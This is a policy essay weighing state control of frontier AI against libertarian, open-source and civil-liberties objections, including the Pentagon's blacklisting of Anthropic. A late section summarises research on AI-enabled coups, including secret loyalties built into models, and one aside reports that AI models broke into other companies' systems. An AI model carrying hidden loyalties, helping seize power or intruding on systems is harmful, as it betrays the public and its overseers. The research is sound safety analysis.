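Safety advocates should take this argument more seriously than the others because, if it is right, ownership would make the government a worse safety regulator. One of Sanders's bills would use the returns from publicly held AI stock to pay for public programmes. Another, which he introduced with Representative Greg Casar in September, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had written rules. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman pointed out in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that these bills conflict, because the more tightly Congress restricts AI, the less money the fund can collect. If Congress came to rely on that money, its members would find it hard to vote for a long pause.

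The best reply is that one agency can own AI companies while another regulates them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, licenses the reactors of the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority and has fined the utility. The government isn't neutral now either, since it taxes AI companies, buys from them and worries about the stock market. Voting shares could also let officials stop a dangerous release from inside the company, whereas a regulator might spend months in court.

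But the separation only works if presidents maintain it. Trump has already put a regulator and a Pentagon official among the leaders of his Super Intelligence Force, so it is hard to believe he would keep a government shareholder away from the regulators.

### Control over models as control over speech

Thierer expects a government with a stake in AI companies to politicise decisions about model design and acceptable answers. He cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' comments about Trump. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that the people who design a chatbot exercise their own right to free expression, and that a government owner could limit the chatbot's use for criticism.

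Carr's targets were private companies, though, and private ownership didn't protect them because he had power over their licences. The example therefore counts against licensing AI models at least as much as against state ownership of AI companies, which is awkward for safety advocates who oppose nationalization but want licensing.

Supporters of public control can also reply that a few executives already decide what chatbots will tell hundreds of millions of people. The First Amendment directly restrains a public agency but not OpenAI. In a March 2026 interview, *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk told Ball, a former Trump AI adviser, that he worries about a government that could use AI for mass surveillance but is also uneasy about private individuals controlling something so important to national security. Mounk doesn't think there is a very good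 answer. Ball thinks very powerful systems are close and still wants them in private hands. He asks people to imagine that the government owned every bank and could see and control whatever they spent.

A libertarian or free-market conservative could agree with an advocate of state control on every technical fact about AI and still disagree about who should control it. Their positions depend on whether they are more afraid of a president or a chief executive having that control.

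### From a small stake to a say in the business

Crews writes that government participation in profits "inevitably becomes government participation in direction". He mostly points to the administration's growing roles, as it already buys from, regulates and subsidizes companies in which it might own shares. Mark Dalton made a longer historical case in the R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026), after OpenAI offered the government a 5% stake. He argues that even a minority stake is a means of control once politicians can influence business decisions.

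The best recent example is U.S. Steel. Thierer notes that the Trump administration used its golden share, which carries a veto, to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Dalton, however, uses the term for partial stakes in general, including ordinary shares with no veto. He also cites research by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which he says found that failures at state-owned companies increase with the degree of government ownership. If so, a small stake should do less harm than a large one, and "inevitably" is too strong.

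Huddleston and DeHaven better explain how a small stake could grow into control. A company that needs federal contracts, antitrust clearance and permits for its data centres can't bargain freely with the government, so even a "voluntary" deal wouldn't be on ordinary market terms. They point out that the administration has made its existing deals without any clear government-wide authority from Congress. They also cite their colleague Ilya Somin's view that Sanders's plan, which would take the stock through a one-time tax, would probably violate the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking property without compensation.

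Supporters could answer by proposing non-voting shares, or by giving the shares to households instead of the government, an idea Ball is open to. Sanders wouldn't want either, because the point of his plan is for the government to direct companies through public votes on their boards. The argument is a bigger problem for a group that says it wants a small stake and no control, because these critics won't believe the stake would stay small.

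### What these writers would accept

Thierer is comfortable with broad taxes and regulations that apply to everybody. Huddleston and DeHaven want lawmakers to first check what existing law covers, avoid a patchwork of state rules, teach people about AI, and put safeguards on the government's own use of data and AI. The Cato Institute's friendly response to a voluntary framework in October suggests that they can also accept safety commitments that companies choose to make.

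Crews accepts much less. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine*, he prefers to manage risk through private insurance and contracts. He would forbid federal subsidies for preferred technologies and have agencies use less AI. He also objects to federally backed test facilities, standards boards and a proposed network of public AI laboratories. Even the Genesis Mission goes too far by that standard, so a group can't avoid his criticism by keeping its proposal small.

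### How far Dean Ball would go

Ball is sceptical of regulation but agrees with safety advocates on much. He was the main staff author of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. He thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, and he told the podcast host Wiblin that AI-assisted bioweapons research is "a real threat model, obviously".

He starts from the view that prices encourage companies to build and the threat of lawsuits encourages them to be careful. He would mostly wait for harms to appear and then pass narrow laws against the ones that courts can't handle. His more detailed proposals go further. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes rules for large AI developers as companies, rather than for particular models or uses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*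 (Ball 2025) would let private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, certify developers who opt in. In return, those developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Many safety advocates would object to the legal protection, but they could negotiate over the rest.

By June 2026 Ball was speaking well of outside verification and of the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He was even interested in having the Federal Trade Commission signal that it wouldn't treat a narrow agreement between companies to slow down as a cartel. Many safety advocates want such an agreement, and the signal would remove an obstacle to it.

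But Ball opposes state control because he thinks a government monopoly on frontier AI could lead to "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties under any president. He is uneasy even about the voluntary testing in Trump's June order, because the details will be secret and intelligence agencies will mostly run it. He also objects on economic grounds. In an essay on the government's recent actions, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Ball argues that developers have only a few months to earn money from a new model before competitors catch up, so every week of official delay is expensive. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he describes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as an "insurance policy" against government control.

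Ball first made these arguments before his move to OpenAI, which Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June. His employer would now lose a great deal from nationalization. He says he will keep writing independently, but a safety group should still treat him as having an interest in the outcome, and as a likely early critic if it endorses a federal AGI project.

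### How much of an ally there is to lose

Free-market writers and safety advocates came closest to agreement in early 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* defended both limits as reasonable. It noted that within one week officials had proposed using the Defense Production Act, implying that the military needed the company's models, and then declared the company a threat. Huddleston and DeHaven thought the government could have cancelled the contract and bought from someone else instead. Ball said he would have resigned over the episode if he had still been in the administration.

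This was agreement about a particular abuse of power, and there is little sign of a joint campaign. But the agreement does extend to the government's own use of AI. Crews wants to prohibit AI in warrantless surveillance, and a safety group could work with him on that without settling their other disagreements.

Much of the agreement on transparency and liability comes from Ball. Thierer's 2025 testimony to Congress, which argued for a federal moratorium on state AI laws, listed "liability threats" among the burdens those laws would impose. He and Thielman later attacked the Sanders-Casar bill for its controls on advanced computing as well as on AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper*, an agenda for Congress, called fears of an AI apocalypse highly speculative. McGarry's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* (2026) blamed state laws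 on a view of technology "myopically obsessed with safety". Americans for Prosperity described people who want to restrict AI as extremists, and said science fiction was keeping a few billionaires awake.

A safety group that endorsed state control would lose few active partners among libertarians and free-market conservatives, because few have ever worked with such groups. It would lose some goodwill from people like Ball, and small-government senators such as Rand Paul might stop listening to it.

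Turning neutral critics into organised opponents would do advocates more harm. The R Street Institute published two attacks on Sanders's ownership plans in June alone, the second being *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026). A safety group that backed state ownership would become a new target for arguments R Street has already written. It might also lose a chance at a narrower law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by Cato in November, Londono (2026) argued that the threat of a presidential veto creates an opening for light regulation that addresses "core concerns". A group that wanted to explore that opening would do better if Cato didn't regard it as a campaign for nationalization.

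The largest cost of an endorsement would be to confirm an old suspicion that safety rules are a route to state ownership. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to get the Energy Department's approval before deploying advanced models. The department's new testing programme would also have to recommend measures for superintelligence, including potential nationalization. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) called this ominous. Another Reason article said Hawley wants companies to submit their models "for potential nationalization" before they can sell them, which presents a possible recommendation about a hypothetical system as the purpose of the whole test.

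Thierer and Thielman drew a similar conclusion from Sanders's bills in September. They read his ban on superintelligence alongside his ownership plan and wrote that one could be forgiven for thinking the real aim was government control. They would probably have opposed the ban anyway, and a safety group that never mentions ownership will still face the accusation. Such a group can deny it now, but if a prominent safety group endorses state control, denial will be harder for every other group that only wants audits or testing, even those that never agreed to the endorsement.

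### Their weight in Trump's party

Free-market groups have done well on regulation under Trump. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group with some interest in claiming the credit, described the innovation section of the White House's 2026 legislative framework as essentially its side's blueprint. The section opposes a new federal AI regulator and leaves oversight to existing agencies. According to a Hoover Institution paper, Trump withdrew a stronger draft of his June order because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. The version he signed says that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

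Libertarians and free-market conservatives have had little success opposing government ownership of companies. Huddleston and DeHaven count more than 20 companies in which the Trump administration has acquired stakes since 2025. DeHaven (2026) suggested in *Government Ownership Stakes in Companies Becoming Routine Under Trump* that Republicans who warn about communists in the Democratic Party might ask why their own administration is so eager to buy pieces of private companies. Trump has said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on some economic matters.

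These think tanks also speak for only part of the right. Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*, whose title quotes Ball on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, reported that most of Trump's loyal supporters applauded that treatment. Hawley, a Republican, wants much more control over AI companies than these think tanks would accept. In *Senator Hawley’s AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*, from Chicago's Morning Answer, Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute conceded that his worries are legitimate and disputed only his remedy.

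Trump seems to take free-market advice when it means leaving AI companies alone, and to ignore it when he wants a deal. Free-market groups such as R Street and Cato will therefore probably have more influence over a licensing bill than over an equity stake. If Trump opposed a licensing bill, it would need many Republican votes, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, and these groups could help persuade Republicans to vote against it. An equity stake might need only the agreement of Trump and the company.

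## Why open-source advocates see state control as a threat

People who build on open-weight models care more about whether they can still download a capable model and run it themselves than about who owns OpenAI. A government that took control of frontier AI for security reasons would have to limit their access to such models.

A model's weights are a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, alter it or pass it on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a developer who publishes the weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). If officials took over frontier AI because they thought it too dangerous for private companies, they could hardly publish the weights themselves, and they would have to stop others from publishing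 an equally capable model, since one public copy would defeat the purpose. They might then want to control the large computing clusters that could train a rival model, and perhaps the research papers that explain how to train one. The United States has similar controls on nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government treats weapons-design information as secret even if a private citizen works it out alone.

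China's government has started to distinguish between using a model and having a copy of it. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use it through a website or an app. The draft is fairly mild, as it exempts anything already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. But in July officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, and The Wire China (2026) reported that the options included barring public release.

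### Which forms of control would limit open weights

| Form | Would it limit open weights? |
|---|---|
| Research programme | No, and the agency could publish the models it pays for |
| Testing | Not directly, though officials might press a developer to hold back a model that worried them |
| Licensing | Yes, if it covers open-weight models, because officials can't undo a mistaken approval |
| Equity stake | Not directly, though free competitors would lower the value of the government's shares |
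| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | Only if an order forbids publication |
| Federal AGI project | Almost certainly for the project's own models, and for everyone else's if the government wants to be the only one with such a system |
| Hard nationalization | Yes if the government's reason is security, but perhaps not if it wants the profits or a public service |

For open-source advocates, the government's reason for taking control matters more than the legal form of that control. A government could buy half of Anthropic to share the profits without affecting open-weight developers, but it could do them far more harm by requiring a licence to publish weights, even if every company stayed in private hands. Open-source developers may therefore like licensing less than nationalization, even when a safety group chooses it as the moderate alternative.

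Some open-source advocates don't separate state ownership from regulation. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (June 2026), Lambert and Xu listed possible government shareholdings and Trump's order on model review as signs of more regulation to come, which they feared would end in a ban on open source.

### SB 1047

Safety groups and open-source developers had a similar fight in California in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable damage, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut the model down. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. Supporters, including Yoshua Bengio, thought it imposed light duties on a handful of rich companies.

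Open-source developers thought California's SB 1047 would stop the companies it covered from publishing model weights. Nobody can shut down a model running on thousands of strangers' computers, and a developer can't easily answer for what those strangers do after modifying it. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that universities and small firms would lose the open models they depended on. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, three organisations that support open AI development, raised their concerns in a joint letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill.

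Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty would apply only to copies the developer still controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model would become responsible for the result. The original developer would still be responsible for cheaper modifications, which are the usual kind, and most opponents stayed opposed. The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by the risk of their uses.

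It is unclear how much the open-source argument influenced Newsom, because some of the largest AI companies were also lobbying him. But the argument gave those companies much more sympathetic allies. Although SB 1047 never banned open weights, *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, cited it as a proposal to limit the distribution of open models. If people could read a bill about safety plans as a limit on open models, they will read a federal AGI project that way too.

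### Where the dispute stands in 2026

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Meta's models were among the best that anyone could download, so an American law could have applied to them. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). These models are also close behind the closed American ones. US government testers put GLM-5.3, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, about four months behind the American frontier, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 carried out a complete software exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview.

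Given that gap, a federal monopoly on a new capability would last only a few months unless the government also kept Chinese weights out of the country. Even that would stop mainly law-abiding users. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, made this argument in July in *6 months to live for open models* (2026). He said that criminals could easily get a banned model as long as China still allowed it, and that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models.

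State control might also make foreigners keener on open weights. Dean Ball told Lambert in their Interconnects conversation that other governments already worry about an American president switching off public services that run on closed American models. They would worry more if the president owned the models.

Lambert expected the administration to ban or indefinitely delay the next generation of open models within six months. Officials had just restricted Fable 5, and OpenAI and Anthropic were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Axios reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks was among the critics who said acting on such warnings could amount to regulatory capture.

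The industry then organised behind Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July with more than 200 signatories, including Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia, Google and even OpenAI signed it. Anthropic didn't sign, but four days later SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that it also opposed blanket bans.

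On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a framework for reviewing new models that left out open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, specified that the exemption was for American open models. Officials would test only closed models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. To a safety advocate this is backwards, because a company can withdraw a closed model if something goes wrong, but not an open one. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argued for including open models now and making the review mandatory later.

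The exemption may not last. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models could face review if their capabilities jumped. The White House hadn't published the framework by mid-October, when Conner called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) and said it was still unclear which models it covered.

The July letter is the best guide to what open-source organisations want from the government. The signatories ask for computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets, and no "premature restrictions on open models". They admit that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions of these models, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They don't mention nationalization or licensing, so it is an inference that their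 argument about single points of failure would apply even more strongly to a single government model.

Lambert was more direct, writing that American technology was starting to look like China's, with "control and government investments", and calling this a very bad outcome. He had also told Ball that he wouldn't advocate a Manhattan Project even to build open models. There is plenty of evidence that the open-source community would fight limits on model weights, but little that it would fight government ownership as such, and some members like one version of government ownership.

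### Two meanings of "public AI"

That version is usually called public AI, meaning government-funded models that people outside government can inspect and use. Within days of Newsom's veto, the Economic Security Project, a progressive advocacy group, promoted two papers on the idea. Its California affiliate had co-sponsored SB 1047, and one of the papers came from Mozilla, which had criticised the bill. The two groups disagreed about open weights but could evidently agree on public AI. Mozilla proposed fairly gentle measures, such as voice data in more languages, public tools for startups, and grants.

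The other paper, Sitaraman's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, was more ambitious. It proposed that the government own and operate its own computing infrastructure, data and models, and regulate private AI companies like utilities. Agencies would then no longer depend on a supplier whose owner might fall out with the president. Public employees and independent researchers could also build frontier models and test them for safety. Sitaraman expected this to complement the private companies, which would carry on as before.

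Glenn Lockwood, who had moved from government supercomputing to the AI industry, didn't think public AI could work. In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), he complained that papers calling for it come from people who don't know the industry. He wrote that the government would have to pay AI researchers more than it pays the president, that data centres would sit idle whenever Congress failed to pass a budget, and that competing with the largest companies was "not tractable, full stop". He also faulted the paper he was critiquing for overlooking open-source software, which companies, universities and governments already build together.

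His points about pay and budgets still hold, and the Genesis Mission's science grants wouldn't change that. His assurance that the industry isn't reckless is less convincing now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders suggest that the government take over the two companies if they fail, which would be a cheaper way to acquire a laboratory. They argue that both companies may never make a lasting profit, because their models are expensive, go out of date within months, and compete with free ones. Congress would oversee the research side as it does the national laboratories, while local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Researchers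 would receive civil-service pay, and those who object could leave. Lockwood's criticism applies here too, because the government might get the computers but lose the people who know how to train the next model.

They promise "open, transparent" models but don't say whether anyone could download the weights. A safety advocate might see public ownership as a way to keep anyone outside the government from getting a copy. A Mozilla engineer would more likely expect to be able to download one. Sitaraman's paper supports both readings, because he wants outside researchers to work on public models but also sees an advantage in the government probably first encountering a superintelligence in a "closed, classified facility".

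Schneier and Sanders avoid the conflict by dismissing artificial general intelligence as fanciful. They want useful public models, which don't need much secrecy if free competitors are only a few months behind. Someone who favours nationalization because they think superintelligence is close could quote this conclusion, but would have to reject most of the reasoning behind it.

### What an advocate could promise

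A group that wants open-source developers to stay neutral has to tell them who may download which models. Its most useful promise would be that the government won't restrict any model that is no more dangerous than those already available to download. It could also promise that agencies will publish the models they fund that meet this standard. If the group wants more dangerous models to be licensed, it could accept the argument in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) that any such licensing system should include free-speech protections.

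Advocates could borrow from existing versions of this compromise. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with a risk assessment deciding how open each should be. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without antitrust trouble if they publish capable open-weight models on a schedule, after independent evaluators approve them.

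Safety advocates who make the promise concede a lot. The line would rise every time a Chinese company published a better model, so if the gap stays near four months, state control would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by about that long. Evaluators will also miss some dangerous capabilities, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. A group that believes a single public copy of some future model could cause a catastrophe can't honestly make the promise without an exception for that model. Lambert would see the exception as the ban he fears, so it would have to be narrow, and open-source developers would want to know who runs the tests.

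Safety advocates would win more goodwill by copying the White House's exemption for American open-weight models, but a company could then escape the rules by publishing its most dangerous model. Advocates could instead oppose limits on American weights until China accepts the same limits. This answers Lambert's objection about banned models, but it would let Beijing decide when the limits take effect.

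None of these promises would win over every signer of the July letter. Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz have money at stake and would probably oppose state control anyway. Mozilla, EleutherAI and university researchers are more likely to listen, and without their support the companies would find it harder to present their opposition as a defence of open science.

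## What civil-liberties groups fear from government-run AI

Civil-liberties groups worry more about what the government would do with an AI model it controlled than about who can download one. They fear surveillance most, because AI can search and connect records about millions of people that no agency has the staff to read. The Pentagon's attempt in 2026 to force Anthropic to drop limits on how the military could use its models shows what government command over an AI company can look like.

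### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and noted that the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk before the dispute.

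In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and lethal decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal decisions. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

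Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin and the R Street Institute both noted that the two threats contradicted each other.

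Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful while agencies phased out Claude. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Even agencies with no part in the dispute complied, including the Treasury, the health department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

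Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. Hegseth had already told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who now helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Michael's better argument was that a commander in combat can't wait for a supplier's permission. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get permission to cross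 one of its limits. But on the morning Anthropic received the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but did not accept that it could blacklist one for disagreeing with it.

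The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, worried that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported in May that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted whether the court could second-guess Hegseth.

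| Government action | Latest ruling |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked it in August |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors to end all business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it in August |
| Supply-chain-risk designation under a defence procurement law | Lin struck it down in August |
| Supply-chain-risk designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | The Washington appeals court upheld it in September |

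On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court was still considering the request when he wrote on 20 November. In the meantime, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain.

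Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts have not decided whether a president can use that law to make a company remove limits from its model. An advocate who favours compulsion would be asking for a power that this administration has already threatened to use for a purpose most safety advocates would dislike.

### Who sided with Anthropic

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, backed Anthropic in March with their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another digital-rights group, filed briefs in both courts with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group; the Cato Institute; the First Amendment Lawyers Association; and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry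 group. These included FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in June.

Anthropic's other supporters were less predictable. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The American Federation of Teachers signed a brief with a group of investors. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only brief supporting the government.

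These groups agreed that the government had mistreated Anthropic, but for different reasons. Hwang (2026), in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, accepted that the Pentagon should have substantial power over supply-chain risks but objected that it had skipped the procedures Congress laid down. The ACLU praised Anthropic's limits as good in themselves, but EFF, in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), declined to call the company morally unimpeachable and complained that Americans should not have to depend on private companies to protect them from surveillance. These groups form another blocking coalition, and many of its members would disagree about almost any AI law.

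Defending a company's right to refuse the Pentagon is also different from opposing state ownership. EFF endorsed Anthropic's argument that the First Amendment doesn't let the government coerce a private company into rewriting its code to serve official ends. The ACLU, CDT and EFF would probably oppose a federal AGI project run by the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, but this is an inference, because the briefs were about retaliation and surveillance.

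### When nobody is left to refuse

A private company can refuse an abusive request, as Anthropic did, and sue the government if officials punish it. A state-owned company might have nobody in a position to do either, because the president or his appointees would choose its managers and could replace any who objected.

The legal basis for Anthropic's win in California would also disappear, because the First Amendment protects private speakers from the government, and a federal agency can't use it against the president. The agency's staff would have less protection too, since the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Other laws protect most civil servants who refuse an order to break the law. But the Pentagon had asked for all *lawful* uses, and Amodei objected that lawful surveillance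 could now go much too far. A civil servant who refused for that reason would probably have no protection.

The ACLU and CDT described a large gap in the law that lets agencies buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers, including data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. A human analyst can read only a little of this data, but AI could use it to assemble detailed accounts of where people go, whom they meet and what they believe. If the government owned the model as well as the data, it could do this without asking any company for help.

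Whether AI companies could refuse government requests would depend on the form of state control. Managers could still refuse if the government held a small equity stake, but hard nationalization would replace them with the government. If a federal AGI project competed with private companies, OpenAI and Anthropic could still refuse, but officials with a good enough model of their own would no longer need to ask them.

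The objection does exaggerate how much protection a private company gives. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms. When it refused to change them, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI instead. Even Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's criticism of the government more clearly than its refusal to change its terms. As EFF noted, Lin left open whether a company's choices about how others may use its technology are protected speech.

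The refusal still helped, mainly by making the disagreement public. Judges, members of Congress and voters learned what the Pentagon wanted and why a supplier thought it dangerous. If the supplier had been an office inside the Pentagon, the disagreement might have ended in a classified meeting.

### Concentration of power as a safety problem

Some AI safety researchers share this fear on a larger scale. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very capable AI, has published two influential pieces on it. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered what would happen if Western countries merged their AGI efforts into one.

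Hadshar and Davidson found the effects on racing and security hard to predict. A merger would end competition between Western companies, but it might make China race harder. A single project might get better government protection, but it would also be a more tempting target for spies. They were more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The project would have no Western rival of similar strength, and fewer people would have access to the most capable systems. Largely for this reason, they tentatively opposed pushing for a merger.

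Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar took the argument further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power illegally has so far needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technicians, and enough refusals can stop a coup. If AI systems can do those people's jobs, the person who commands the systems may no longer need their consent. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

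- a leader replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him
- somebody builds secret loyalties into systems that others then rely on
- a small group gets exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at things such as cyberattacks, weapons design or planning

A federal AGI project could make exclusive access more likely, and one directed by the president could also give him systems that obey him alone. But the chief executive of a private company could build secret loyalties into its models or keep the best model for himself. The researchers therefore want checks on companies as well as governments, including outside audits for hidden loyalties and access to powerful systems for more than one institution. They warn against control by any small group, so their work doesn't support simply leaving AI to the companies.

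A safety group that backed state control would therefore face some opposition from its own side. It could tell the ACLU that extinction matters more than privacy, but that argument wouldn't answer Davidson, who considers an AI-enabled coup a catastrophic risk in its own right.

### Would a public owner be easier to hold to account?

Supporters of state control can fairly reply that nobody elected Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman. Private owners can change their terms whenever they like, and a company under financial pressure may abandon its principles. Courts have more authority over a public body than over a private company. The Supreme Court held in 1995 that Amtrak, the passenger railway the government created and controls, must respect the First Amendment even though Congress had declared that it was not a government agency. The Freedom of Information Act covers government-controlled corporations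 but not private companies such as OpenAI. Congress can also summon officials, cut their budgets and write limits into law.

Such limits would be better than Anthropic's contract terms in one important way, because they would apply to every model the government used, whoever made it. Civil-liberties groups agree with this part of the reply. EFF blames Congress for leaving people's privacy to negotiations between the military and a company. The ACLU and CDT support the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bipartisan bill that would stop the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. But Congress could pass that bill without taking over an AI company. Since the strongest safeguard for a state-owned company is also available if AI stays private, an advocate would still have to explain what state ownership adds.

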